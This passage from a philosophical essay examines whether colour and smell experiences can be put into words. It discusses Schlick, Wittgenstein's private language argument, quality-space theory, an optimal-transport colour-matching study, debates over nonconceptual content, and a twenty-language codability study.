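- "Tomatoes look red to me."

The last sentence is a verbal report in the full sense, and it also matches, because the brother learned to say "looks red" of the way tomatoes look to him. If Anna adds that they look like *this*, he can add the same words. The only difference is in what it is like for each of them to see red, and no sentence they exchange conveys that.

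Schlick says it is meaningless to assert that content is the same in two minds, or even in one mind at different times. Most people would describe the case by saying "tomatoes look to him the way grass looks to her", but on Schlick's view that sentence describes nothing, not even a hidden fact. This is awkward for him, because he needs content to be real enough for the blind man to lack it, yet he won't let anyone say it is the same as any other content. When he revised the lecture, he called some of his own ways of talking about content "entirely misleading".

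Philosophers who allow that the swap is possible hold that Anna and her brother are both fully conscious of what they cannot convey.

### Carnap and Wittgenstein on the inexpressible

Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Vienna Circle, thought that such talk rested on a confusion about language. In section 81 of *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), he collected suspicious sentences from his own circle and its allies, including one that said nobody can describe or communicate the qualities in the stream of consciousness. Carnap tested philosophical sentences by trying to translate them into sentences about words. "Five is a number" becomes "'Five' is a number-word". He took "There are inexpressible objects" to mean that there are objects without names, and translated this as "There are names of objects which are not names of objects". Similarly, "the inexpressible experience blue" becomes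 the claim that the experience-word "blue" is not an experience-word. Both translations are contradictions. Carnap admitted that the writers had probably meant something else, but doubted that they could say what it was.

The argument depends on the premise that talk about things without names is talk about names. This is false in ordinary cases. For example, "There are islands that nobody has named" doesn't mean that some island-names are not island-names. Within a few years Carnap accepted, under the influence of the logician Alfred Tarski, that a theory of language may discuss what words refer to. He could still have replied that anyone can name an island, whereas the experience is supposed to resist naming. But Schlick said that one can name the remainder and that the name conveys nothing.

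Wittgenstein's private language argument, in *Philosophical Investigations*, is a more serious problem for Schlick because it challenges the idea that a person can name a private sensation at all. Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The man can't define "S" for anyone else, so he concentrates on the sensation and tries to memorize its connection with the sign. If "S" is the right word the next time only because the sensation seems the same to him, then there is no difference between using "S" correctly and seeming to. Checking one memory against another doesn't help, and Wittgenstein compares it to buying several copies of the morning paper to find out whether its report is true.

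He also imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might hold different things, or nothing. If people still had a use for the word, they wouldn't be using it to name the thing in the box. Likewise, "red" would work the same way for Anna and her brother, whatever each of them experienced.

The premise is that a word means something only if its user could misapply it, and if something besides his own impression would make that a mistake. A. J. Ayer replied in 1954 that all checking ends with somebody recognising something. If you check your memory of a train's departure time against the timetable, you still have to recognise the figures. That is true, but a missed train can show you that you misread them, whereas nothing could show the diarist that he was wrong. If "S" turned out to go with a rise in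 blood pressure, a blood pressure reading could show him, but then a doctor could learn the word too. The argument therefore seems to succeed against a name that attaches only to the remainder.

But defenders of the remainder don't need such a name. "Tomatoes look to him the way grass looks to her" contains only public words. Calling it meaningless requires the further premise that a comparison makes sense only if somebody could verify it. If the swap happened to Anna overnight, she would wake up, find that grass looks the way tomatoes used to look, and say so. Since that comparison makes sense, it is hard to see why the same comparison between two people would not.

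### Qualities as positions

A philosopher can also accept that the question makes sense and answer that the relations leave nothing out. Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, defends this answer with his quality-space theory. An experimenter makes two stimuli more alike until a person can only just tell them apart. The remaining difference is called a just noticeable difference. With enough of these differences, one can construct a space with dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness, in which every colour the person can discriminate has a position. To tell two colours apart, the person must be in states that differ correspondingly, so the same space is also a map of the mental qualities. Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, use "mental red" for the property whose place on that map corresponds to the place of red among the colours of things.

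If this is right, enough sentences like Schlick's about the leaf would say everything there is to say about the quality of seeing it. It also puts a strict condition on swaps. Let *d*(*a*, *b*) be how different colours *a* and *b* look to Anna, and let *f* be the swap, so that whatever looks *a* to Anna looks *f*(*a*) to her brother. They will agree about every pair of colours only if

*d*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) = *d*(*a*, *b*) for all *a* and *b*.

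An undetectable swap has to be a symmetry of the colour space, as exchanging points and planes is a symmetry of projective geometry. Colours don't seem to have such a symmetry. The most vivid yellow is light and the most vivid blue is dark, so Anna thinks a lemon is closer in colour to a white plate than to a black one. If the lemon looked deep blue to her brother, he would disagree. If black and white were also swapped for him, he would agree with her, and we would have to look for a discrepancy elsewhere.

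Rosenthal says that no known sense has a symmetrical quality space, so someone could always detect a swap of qualities. He adds that a creature with a symmetrical space couldn't distinguish the stimuli on one side from those on the other. This second claim seems wrong. If hues formed a perfect circle with red and green at opposite ends, red and green would be as easy to tell apart as any two hues could be, and the circle would still match its mirror image. In such a space, relations alone would not determine which quality was which. Quality-space theory therefore depends on the empirical claim that real quality spaces are asymmetrical.

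A lopsided space rules out only swaps among the same qualities, so Anna's brother might have a completely different set arranged in the same pattern. Rosenthal replies that people believe in such hidden differences only because they assume that qualities are conscious by nature. He cites a 2014 experiment by Norman and colleagues in which a colour that participants did not consciously see affected their response to the next colour if the two matched in surface colour, but not if they matched in spectral reflectance. Rosenthal takes this as evidence that colour qualities can affect responses without being conscious. People who believe in hidden differences can answer that only the processing of colour was unconscious, and that redness itself was absent. But then redness isn't needed to tell colours apart, and Rosenthal asks what it does when it is present. Suppose Anna says she suspects that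 her red is different from her brother's. If the difference affects nothing she does, it didn't cause her to say this, and she would be right only by coincidence.

Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, propose another way to avoid a remainder. They defend integrated information theory, which equates each experience with a structure of causes and effects in the physical system that has it. They agree that all quality is structure, but they look for that structure within a single experience rather than in its relations to other experiences. Visual space, for instance, feels extended because of how the parts of the experience are related. If seeing red had an inner structure too, then by Schlick's principle somebody could express it. But we find no parts in redness when we introspect, so for colours this is still a conjecture.

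### Matching colours without labels

Experiments can test whether colour space is lopsided enough to expose a swap. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Tsuchiya, Oizumi and colleagues (2025) asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with colour blindness, mostly red-green, to judge online how different two colours looked. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody judged more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and made a map for each group, in which colours that looked more different lay further apart.

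The usual way to compare two such maps is to assume that red on one corresponds to red on the other and then calculate how well the distances agree. That assumption is exactly what the swapped-colours case calls into question, so Kawakita and colleagues removed the labels. Their method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for a matching *G* between the colours of the two maps that makes this sum as small as possible:

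Σ (*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D*′(*k*, *l*))² × *G*(*i*, *k*) × *G*(*j*, *l*)

Here *D*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between colours *i* and *j* on one map, *D*′(*k*, *l*) is the distance between *k* and *l* on the other, and *G*(*i*, *k*) is the weight with which the method matches *i* to *k*. The sum is small when colours that are far apart on one map have partners that are far apart on the other. The method is in effect searching for the *f* of the previous section, with some tolerance for noise. Only afterwards did the researchers restore the labels to see whether red had landed on red. They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups and obtained these averages:

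| Groups compared | Same colour is the best match | Same colour among the best 3 | Same colour among the best 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The first row is good evidence that colour space is asymmetric. If swapping reds and greens had preserved the distances almost as well as leaving them in place, the method should often have matched reds with greens. The third row shows that the method can also detect a real difference. In one comparison in that row, distances on the two maps correlated fairly strongly (0.66), but reds and greens lay close together on the colour-blind map, and the matching failed. Noisy answers can't explain the failure, because the colour-blind groups matched each other slightly better than the typical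 groups did.

The result provides little evidence about any two individuals, though, because the researchers drew both typical groups at random from the same pool. If one person in ten saw colours differently, both averages would include about the same share of such people, and the maps would still match. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person. The team said in a University of Tokyo press release that it planned to do this.

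Even a perfect match between Anna and her brother would not prove that their experiences are the same. Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects to press coverage that called the study the strongest evidence yet for shared colour experience. He points out that language models can also produce colour similarities that match those of typical perceivers, which doesn't show that they experience colours. Kawakita and colleagues also describe matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* applied the method to the language model GPT-4 and found that its colour map matched that of colour-blind people at a rate of only 1.08%, which is chance. This is roughly what Schlick would have predicted, since GPT-4 learned largely from text and words can convey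 the structure of typical colour vision, whether or not they convey anything else.

Some researchers have hoped to use the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, to derive the qualities of experiences from the relations between them. As Hendren and colleagues describe the idea, an object's relations to all other objects characterise it completely. But the theorem applies to objects within one category. Applying it to Anna and her brother would require knowing how her red is related to his, and nobody has a way to measure that.

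It is also unclear whether similarity judgements measure experience at all. Kawakita and colleagues concede that the judgements may partly reflect what people know about colours. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a related study in which children as young as three rated the similarity of nine colours on a touch screen. The researchers concluded that children's colour experience has much the same structure as adults'. Bosten and Franklin (2025) object in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* that models of simple colour signals from early in the visual system already account well for such ratings, so the ratings can't isolate anything specific to experience. They also reproduced the study's differences between age groups by adding noise to adults' answers.

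The point about early signals need not trouble Rosenthal, because he thinks a quality just is whatever property of a perceptual state lets a person tell stimuli apart. But on his view, blue's relations to all other colours fix what it is like. If red and green have different positions in the colour space of colour-blind participants, then blue must be different for them too, even though they may have no trouble recognising it. Allen makes the general point that one difference in the structure alters the relations throughout. Rosenthal could say that the two blues are nearly the same because nearly all their relations are. He would then need a way to measure how similar two positions in different spaces are, but the sum that Kawakita and colleagues minimise compares whole maps, not single colours.

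## The view that experience is more finely grained than concepts

Kawakita and colleagues tested 93 colours, a small sample of the millions that colour scientists estimate people can tell apart. English has eleven basic colour terms, and even a decorator who knows hundreds of paint names has no name for most of the shades she sees. The philosopher Gareth Evans built an argument on this mismatch in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He asked whether we really understand the proposal that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can discriminate, and plainly thought the proposal false. Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, quotes the sentence leading up to this question, in which Evans says that concepts would have to be "endlessly fine-grained" to account for the information we get from the senses.

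The argument threatens *conceptualism*, the view that perceptual experience represents the world entirely by means of concepts the perceiver has. It is easiest to follow with two neighbouring shades, which philosophers like to call red-24 and red-25, as if they came from a paint chart. Adapted from Abath (2008), in *The Constitution Argument Against Conceptualism*, it goes like this:

1. Anna looks at red-24 and a moment later at red-25, and they look different to her. Her two experiences therefore represent different colours.
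2. Anna has no concept that fits one of these shades and not the other. She can only classify both as red.
3. If conceptualism is true, two experiences that involve the same concepts in the same order have the same content.
4. Anna's experiences involve the same concepts but differ in content. So conceptualism is false, and part of what she experiences is nonconceptual.

Both sides accept that experience is as detailed as the first step requires, and the third step only spells out the conceptualist view. The argument therefore depends on the second step. It needs only one pair of shades for which Anna lacks concepts, so it would still apply to her if she learned a thousand paint names.

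According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), Evans thought that information from the senses is unconscious until it feeds into a system that thinks and applies concepts. On that view Anna needs some concepts to see red consciously, but apparently not a concept of exactly this red. Evans did not use the argument to show that people are conscious of more than they can conceptualise, but later philosophers have mostly applied it directly to conscious experience.

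Richard Heck's version of the argument, from 2000, is about description. Heck's desk shows many shades of brown, the loudspeakers on it have slightly curved faces, and leaves are fluttering outside the window. Heck's experience represents all this far more precisely than any description Heck could give, because Heck lacks the descriptive resources, not the time. Abath objects that someone might have a concept without having a word for it, which is a fair objection if the argument is meant to refute conceptualism. But the reporting reading of the selectivity thesis is about what a speaker can tell a listener, and missing words matter as much to that as missing concepts.

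Heck also noticed that the argument may prove less than its supporters want. It shows that Anna can be in a certain state without having the concepts that specify its content. Philosophers still disagree about whether it follows that the content differs in *kind* from the content of a belief. Either way, the argument is a problem for the selectivity thesis, according to which Anna could neither report such content nor be conscious of it.

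Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, argues that even a name for every shade and shape would not fully capture experience, because people can perceive the same property in different ways. The physicist Ernst Mach's example is a figure that one can see as either a square or a regular diamond. A conceptualist can reply that "square" and "diamond" are two concepts, so the difference is conceptual. Peacocke's musical example is harder to answer. A listener can hear middle C played together with the F sharp above it as an augmented fourth or as a diminished fifth, depending on the key the interval seems to belong to. The two sound different even to listeners who have never learned what fourths and fifths are.

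### From a picture to a statement

Evans's argument does not explain why concepts should be coarser than experience. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, explains this by proposing that coarseness is what makes something a concept. He adapts the terms "analogue" and "digital". A signal carries the information that something is *F* in digital form if it carries no information about that thing beyond what follows from its being *F*. If the signal carries anything more specific about the thing, it carries the information that the thing is *F* in analogue form.

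In his example, a photograph can show that there is coffee in a cup only by also showing roughly how much there is, how dark it is, and the cup's size, shape, colour and position. The sentence "There is coffee in the cup" conveys only what every photograph of coffee in a cup has in common. It does not tell a listener whether the cup is full or nearly empty, whether somebody has added milk, what size or colour the cup is, or which way the handle points.

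The speaker can put some of the detail back. "The blue cup is half full of black coffee" restores three features, but it still fits countless different scenes. Dretske thinks a sentence could in principle express everything in the photograph, but it would have to be enormously complex. Pictures have the opposite limitation, since they must show some details that a sentence can leave out. I can say that a yellow ball is between a red one and a blue one without saying which is on the left, but I cannot draw the three balls without deciding which goes there.

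Dretske illustrates what the loss of detail achieves with a device for learner drivers. A speedometer registers any speed from 0 to 99 mph and feeds it to a converter with four tones, one for each gear. The third tone sounds at any speed from 25 to 49, so the driver hears the same tone at 32 as at 43. The device treats these two speeds as the same only because it discards the difference between them. By Dretske's figures, 6.65 bits of information go in and 2 come out. Dretske holds that all classification works this way. Perception delivers detailed information, and conceptualising it means extracting one piece and ignoring the rest.

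It follows that learning a concept need not change what a person perceives. A child with sharp eyes may take in more from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher and still not know that it is a daffodil. She needs to learn to extract that fact from the information she is already getting. Rosenthal's example of the music student who begins to hear the oboes separately suggests that concepts sometimes do change how things seem. Dretske claims only that they need not, and the daffodil example makes that believable.

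But Dretske's definition does not by itself separate experience from thought. If Anna believes that the cup is half full of coffee, her belief carries the information that there is coffee in it, and also something more specific. By the definition, her belief carries the information that there is coffee in the cup in analogue form, yet the belief is made entirely of concepts. Bermúdez and Cahen (2024), in *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*, cite Philippe Chuard's related suggestion that the distinction may only mark two types of conceptual content. So Dretske explains how a detailed experience could turn into a coarse report, but he still needs Evans's argument, or another like it, to show that the detail was nonconceptual.

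### "That shade"

John McDowell, the best-known conceptualist, rejects the second step of Evans's argument. In *Mind and World* (1994) he grants that Anna has no general concept of red-24, but points out that she can look at the sample and think "that shade". As *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content* quotes him, this phrase expresses a concept "exactly as fine-grained as the experience". The concept is this fine-grained because the sample in front of her determines what it refers to. If she turns to red-25 and thinks "that shade" again, she has a different concept. Bill Brewer gave the same reply in 1999. Both argue that experience is conceptual because they think it could not otherwise give anyone a reason for a belief.

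Critics pointed out that "that shade" includes the general concept of a shade, which a small child may lack while seeing colours perfectly well. McDowell then changed the phrase to "coloured thus". Peacocke thinks this kind of repair does not go far enough. One person may think of a figure as "that rectangle" and another as "that straight-sided figure", although it looks exactly the same to both. Someone hearing a clarinet for the first time can think "That's beautiful", meaning the timbre, before she has any concept of timbre.

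Heck, Peacocke and others also argue, against McDowell, that Anna can think "that shade" *because* she sees the shade, so the thought cannot be what gives her experience its content. Brewer replies that this objection wrongly assumes that the experience causes the demonstrative thought. On his view, seeing the colour consists in having a content that includes the demonstrative concept. This view is consistent, but it gives people who doubt conceptualism no reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that McDowell's reply is at most a defence. It shows that Anna could form a concept for every shade she sees, but to establish conceptualism he would have to show that she couldn't see the shade without one.

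The most discussed objection starts from a condition that McDowell himself imposes. He says that "that shade" expresses a genuine concept only if Anna's ability to pick out the colour lasts a little longer than the experience. Otherwise she would be like the man in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* who says "I know how tall I am" and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it. Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, turns this into a *re-identification condition*, which says that a person has a demonstrative concept of something only if they can identify it again reliably, though not infallibly, after an interval that may be very short.

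Kelly then imagines an experiment in which a woman sees two chips in similar shades of green side by side and consistently says that they differ. The experimenter then shows her one of the chips ten times and asks each time whether it is the colour that was on her left. She says yes five times and no five times. She can evidently see the difference between the shades, but by McDowell's own condition she has no concept of either. Kelly thinks that most people have been in her position. You compare two paint chips, decide that one would be better for the bedroom, drop them, and cannot tell which one you chose.

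A conceptualist could answer that the woman does not really experience the two greens. Kelly says that this makes conceptualism true by definition, and the objection seems fair, since telling colours apart by looking at them is a clear case of experience. A better answer is that she has one experience, of the *difference* between the greens, and has a concept for that difference. Kelly is unsure how to rule this out, but points out that differences vary too. The difference between one pair of greens may look slightly larger than the difference between another pair, and she might be unable to re-identify those differences either. Rosenthal would probably welcome the conceptualist's second answer, since his higher-order thoughts can describe qualities by comparison.

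Others reject the re-identification condition. In *Demonstrative Concepts Without Re-Identification*, Chuard examines several versions of it and argues that none is necessary. Kelly also doubts McDowell's reason for it, because while Anna is looking at a colour, she can already think that it is darker than a McIntosh apple and lighter than Burgundy wine. She is using "that colour" in more than one thought, which is much of what one expects of a concept. But if these critics are right, the concept may last only as long as she is looking at the colour. Peacocke accepts such short-lived demonstrative concepts but still denies that they explain experience, for the reasons already given.

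Settegast writes that the prevalent opinion is now that nonconceptualists have won on this point, but disagrees. On Settegast's reading of McDowell, an experience and a judgement can share the same conceptual content, which takes a sensory form in the experience and a linguistic form in the judgement. Settegast argues that the critics mistake the form of experience for extra content. This might rescue conceptualism, but it would not help Anna tell her brother which red she saw.

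For that she needs a concept he shares, and "that shade" is a shared concept only while both of them can see the sample. If she says on the telephone that she wants the kitchen walls "that shade", he understands the words but learns nothing about the colour. The speaker has to see the sample too. Peacocke observes that a man can point over his shoulder at a wall he has not seen and say "that shade". His words refer to a colour, but he has no perceptual concept of it. Heck raises the case of a person who hallucinates a shade that nothing in the world has, so the phrase has no sample to refer to.

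Sharing a sample may not be enough either. Suppose sunlight falls on half of a white wall. In another paper, Kelly pointed out that the two halves look the same colour and yet look different, so "that colour" picks out the same colour in both and does not capture the difference. Peacocke answered that the perceiver can also use concepts of lighting. She can say that the left half is in the sun, but she again needs a demonstrative, such as "lit like that", to specify exactly how bright it looks.

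### Shades that nobody can recognise again

Kelly's argument requires only that we can imagine a person who cannot recognise shades. The philosopher Diana Raffman had argued in 1995 that people are normally like this. They can discriminate far more shades side by side than they can identify when they meet them again, a limit she calls the *memory constraint*. Metzinger and Walde's *Commentary on Jakab’s Ineffability of Qualia* illustrates it with two neighbouring shades, turquoise-34 and turquoise-35. A person who sees both together can tell them apart, but if she sees only one of them after a short break, she cannot say which it is. Metzinger and Walde take pure red, yellow, green and blue to be the only exceptions, which leaves thousands of shades that people can discriminate but not reliably recognise. Perhaps the pure hues are easier to recognise because a person can check for them without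 remembering a sample, for example by checking that a yellow has no trace of red or green in it.

The constraint explains why no lasting concept forms. To classify a new sample as turquoise-34, Anna would need to recognise it as the same shade as before, and her memory does not keep enough detail for that. Metzinger and Walde therefore describe turquoise-34 as available to *attention*, because Anna can focus on it and compare it with its neighbours, but not to *cognition*, by which they mean forming and applying concepts. They suggest that this division made sense for our ancestors, who had to compare fruits in front of them to find the ripe ones but gained little from remembering each exact shade.

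Metzinger and Walde also say that people cannot even think about such shades. This follows from the constraint if it means that people cannot think of a shade later, without a sample. But it is too strong as a claim about someone looking at the shade, because she can think that this turquoise is greener than that one. They also claim that people cannot form the concepts even in principle, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that training, such as learning to paint, can refine a person's experience of colour. If a painter learned to recognise turquoise-34, that would show that the limit depends on practice. The constraint also doesn't show that the shade cannot have a public name. Metzinger and Walde themselves suggest that scientists could identify a shade by the brain activity that goes with it, which would let them check whether the name applies without relying on anyone's memory.

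The constraint concerns memory, which is only part of ineffability. Metzinger and Walde are commenting on a paper by Zoltan Jakab, who wanted to explain why no description of red enables a person who has never seen it to experience it. Someone who knows blue and triangles can imagine a blue triangle from a description, because the experience has parts that we can name. Jakab holds that red has no such parts. Metzinger and Walde reply that parts would not help. Orange is reddish and yellowish, but describing it that way works only for people who know red and yellow. If red had parts, the same problem would arise for those parts, and so on. At every stage, a description would convey only how the parts fit together, much as Schlick said.

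They also deny that colours are self-contained units of experience. In experiments in the 1950s, Walter Cohen had people look at uniform coloured light that filled their whole view. After about three minutes, 80 per cent of the reports described a field with no colour. In one of the studies, five of the sixteen observers at some point stopped seeing anything at all. An experience of red seems to need something that isn't red around it. A complete description of how a tomato looks would then have to include its surroundings, so there would be even more to put into words.

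### Reporting without words

Anna can report a colour without having a concept of it. She can pick the matching chip from a fan of samples, or adjust a coloured lamp until its light looks the same as the leaf. If she posts the chip to her brother, he can use it to pick out the leaf's colour from a hundred similar greens. She has then given him content that neither of them has a concept for.

Peacocke uses matching to separate experience from memory. If someone could match shades that she sees together but could never recognise a shade again, however short the interval, that would show that her experience is fine-grained even though she lacks the concepts McDowell requires. Matching can also measure how much words leave out. Levinson and Majid describe tasks in which one person describes a colour and another has to find it in an array. If the second person does better with a chip than with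 a description, the difference reflects content that the first person had but did not convey in words.

These methods have weaknesses too. A match shows which colours look alike to Anna, but not how they look. If her eyes made everything yellower, they would affect the leaf and the lamp equally, and she would choose the same setting. Her brother with swapped colours would also choose it. Matching from memory is subject to Raffman's constraint, so if Anna saw the leaf yesterday, the lamp will help her only a little more than words. Drawing takes skill, and a drawing can include details the person doesn't remember. A witness may remember that one man was taller than the other, but not by how much. Her drawing has to show a specific difference in height, which the police may take for something she saw.

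Choosing between paint chips, like Anna's choice between two pots of coffee, is evidence against the consciousness reading if that reading is about access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is harder to test, because people might in principle match colours without experiencing them. Peacocke puts more weight on animals and infants, who presumably see a brown tree against green grass much as adults do, but without adult concepts. Evans would have replied that without concepts they see nothing consciously. For adults, it is hard to believe that two greens look different only to the extent that the observer has words for them. A follower of Rosenthal can answer that she needs only a comparative concept such as "bluer". But, as with the two wines, an absent listener could not learn from the comparison which shade she sees.

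The reporting reading holds only as a claim about words. It is false if reports include chips and lamp settings, since Anna has just reported a shade that fits no concept she shares with her brother. If only statements count, it is true in the common situation where the listener cannot see the sample and the two of them have no standard to refer to. Anna then cannot tell her brother exactly which green she is looking at, even though she has the leaf in front of her and remembers the word for every colour she knows. So neither forgetting nor a blocked route to speech explains why she cannot tell him, though by the next day forgetting may explain most of it.

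Even this version of the claim depends on people's equipment. Suppose Anna and her brother own the same model of lamp, with numbers on its dials. She can read out three numbers over the telephone, and he can set his lamp to the same green. Schlick could not call this transporting a specimen, because only words have passed between them. Yet neither has learned to recognise the shade. They can think of it only as "the green at that setting", which is like remembering that a rose was the perfect colour for a wall without remembering the colour.

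## The view that any content can be given words, and the evidence from twenty languages

The numbers on the lamps' dials let Anna and her brother talk about a green that neither of them had a word for. Somebody first had to build the lamps and number the dials, but nothing prevented this. Several philosophers think that whenever a word is missing, somebody could similarly supply one.

The logician Alfred Tarski gave the simplest reason for thinking any content can be given words in the 1930s. He wrote that everyday language is not finished or closed, that nobody has laid down which words its speakers may add, and that in a sense those words already belong to it. Levinson and Majid cite the remark as a denial that anything is ineffable, but Tarski was describing a difficulty. He wanted to define truth for a language, and he saw no way to do that if nobody could list the language's sentences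 in advance.

In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle turned this openness into a principle of expressibility, that anything a speaker can mean can be said. If a language lacks the words, its speakers can always add them. The principle does not guarantee that the words will produce every effect the speaker wants, such as a feeling or a poetic impression, or that anyone else will understand them. Searle left out the second guarantee because he did not want to rule out a private language. Anna could therefore satisfy the principle by inventing a word for the aroma of this coffee, even if her brother learned nothing from it. Wittgenstein would ask whether she had meant anything by the word. So the principle can be true without affecting the reporting reading, which is about *shared* vocabulary.

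Perhaps every shade has a word in some possible language, but it doesn't follow that a single possible language could have words for them all, still less that people could learn it. According to Levinson and Majid, the Vatican has kept a reference set of 30,000 labelled colour chips since the 1500s for reproducing mosaics. That is surely more labels than anyone could apply from memory, and they are usable because each comes with a chip.

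### Untranslatable languages and new ways to introspect

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can make no sense of a language that nobody else could translate. If we met creatures who made complicated noises, we could show that the noises were speech only by working out what the creatures believed and meant, and by then we would have begun to translate. Davidson also thought we can't make sense of sentences that are true but untranslatable, because we understand truth in another language through statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half is a translation. He didn't think partial failures of translation threatened his argument either, because we can recognise that the creatures disagree with us about one thing only if we take them to agree with us about most others.

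Thomas Nagel replied in 1986 by imagining people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. One of them could use Davidson's argument to conclude, falsely, that nobody has thoughts these people couldn't translate. Even if the argument were sound, it would apply to beliefs and sentences, not to experiences. An English speaker can translate everything a Jahai hunter says about a smell, borrowing the word if necessary, and still not know what the smell is like.

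Paul Churchland made a bolder claim that covered awareness as well as speech. In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985), he argued that people introspect with whatever concepts they have learned, and that they could learn better ones. Someone who has studied music can hear which notes make up a chord, where a beginner hears a single sound. Churchland thought people could likewise learn to recognise their own sensations as patterns of brain activity, and describe them that way as readily as they now say "red" or "sour".

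This proposal is more practical than it sounds, because a learner would guess which pattern she was in, a brain scanner would show whether she was right, and she would improve. Unlike the man with the diary, she could check her guesses against something other than her own impression. But Diana Raffman's memory constraint limits how fine the new concepts could be, unless training also improves memory. A listener who had never been in the state would learn from the report only where that state lies among others, as Schlick said.

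### Facts that nobody could state

On the other side, André Kukla defended the idea of ineffability in *Ineffability and Philosophy* (2005). Levinson and Majid agree with him that every attempt to show the idea is incoherent has failed. A language with gaps is easy to build. *Ineffability* (Gäb, 2020) describes one that has only the natural numbers, a plus sign and a minus sign. Its speakers cannot say that 3 × 3 = 9, or that 5 − 7 = −2.

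Adding symbols closes gaps like these, which Gäb contrasts with a kind of ineffability that comes from the mind. A sign gets its meaning from somebody's concept, so people who cannot form the concept cannot create the sign, however many words they add. On this view, the limit belongs to a type of mind, and a different creature might not have it. Gäb excludes what Kukla calls "unreportability". For example, nobody can truthfully say "I am asleep", but the sentence still expresses the fact, and somebody else can report it.

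Are there any facts that a human mind could not represent at all? Hofweber, in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, sets out four reasons to think so:

1. Human minds evolved to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, and it would be surprising if they could represent everything else too.
2. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that Greece has an economic crisis. Some other creature could stand to us as we stand to the bee.
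3. A language with a finite vocabulary and sentences of finite length has only countably many sentences, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. But there are uncountably many real numbers, and for each of them there is the fact that it is a real number.
4. If the facts and what we can represent coincided exactly, that would need an explanation, and none is in sight.

The facts might also be well hidden. Hofweber compares us to integers who can add, subtract and multiply. These operations always give another integer, so they never come across ½, though it lies between two of them, and they conclude that integers are all there is.

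Hofweber nevertheless concludes that every fact can be stated, because of what he thinks "everything" means in this context. Suppose Anna says that the coffee is burnt, so Anna said something. On the usual view, "something" here refers to a proposition, and there might be propositions beyond our reach. Hofweber thinks it refers to no item, much as in "my daughter wants something" when she wants a unicorn. He takes "Anna said something" as shorthand for an endless list: Anna said that the coffee is burnt, or she said that it is raining, or she said that snow is white, and so on through the sentences of our language. "Every fact can be stated" is then shorthand for another list: that the coffee is burnt can be stated, that it is raining can be stated, and so on. Each entry is true because we have just stated it. He concludes that nothing is ineffable, and that there cannot be a creature that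 stands to us as we stand to the bee.

Hofweber expects this to look like a trick. He answers that it only seems so to someone who pictures facts as a stock of things already there for us to describe, and he regards the choice between the two accounts as a largely empirical question about language. But with a few more logical words, speakers of Gäb's little language could say the same about themselves. They would be right in their own terms, yet we could point to 3 × 3 = 9 as a fact their language can't express. Hofweber can reply that they could learn multiplication, and that his thesis concerns what is possible in principle. That is fair, but it means the thesis doesn't help us find out what a particular language leaves out.

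It also gives little help with coffee. Hofweber sets feelings aside at the start. If someone says "words can't express how happy I am", he thinks "very, very happy" describes the degree well enough but doesn't give the listener a sense of the feeling. In answering the third argument, he assumes that speakers can refer to any object they like, so they can state the fact about each real number in the form "*that* is a real number". By the same assumption, Anna can state that the leaf is *that* shade, but her brother had trouble on the telephone because he did not have the shade in front of him.

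### Blaming the language or blaming the mind

None of these arguments explains why English speakers find colours easy to describe and smells hard. Levinson and Majid distinguish two kinds of explanation. One is that the parts of the brain that handle smells pass too little information to the parts that handle speech. The other is that the information gets through, but language has a limited vocabulary and is bad at exact measurements. They point out that no language seems to have a word for a nose that makes an angle of 135 degrees with the forehead.

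The two explanations can predict the same failure, so finding a human sense whose perceptions are described badly by speakers of every language would not decide between them. Finding that speakers of some languages describe them well would be more informative, because it would show that human brains are capable of it and that speakers who struggle lack something other people have acquired.

For *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018) tested 313 people in 20 languages, including three unrelated sign languages, and obtained 44,091 descriptions. Field linguists who knew the communities showed people 80 colour chips and 20 pictures of shapes, played them 20 sounds, and had them touch 10 textures, taste five substances and smell common odours from a booklet. For each, they asked the equivalent of "What colour is this?" or "What smell is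 this?" Deaf signers skipped the sounds, and speakers of Mian and Semai declined to taste anything, mainly for fear of witchcraft.

The researchers measured codability by how far people agreed on a name. If *N* people describe a stimulus and *n*₁ of them use one name, *n*₂ another, and so on, the index is

*D* = Σ *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

Suppose ten people smell an onion. Five give one name, three a second and two a third. The numerator is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28, the denominator is 10 × 9 = 90, and the index is about 0.31. This is the chance that two people picked at random from the ten gave the same name. The index is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if no two people do. Anyone who gives no description is counted as having given a unique one.

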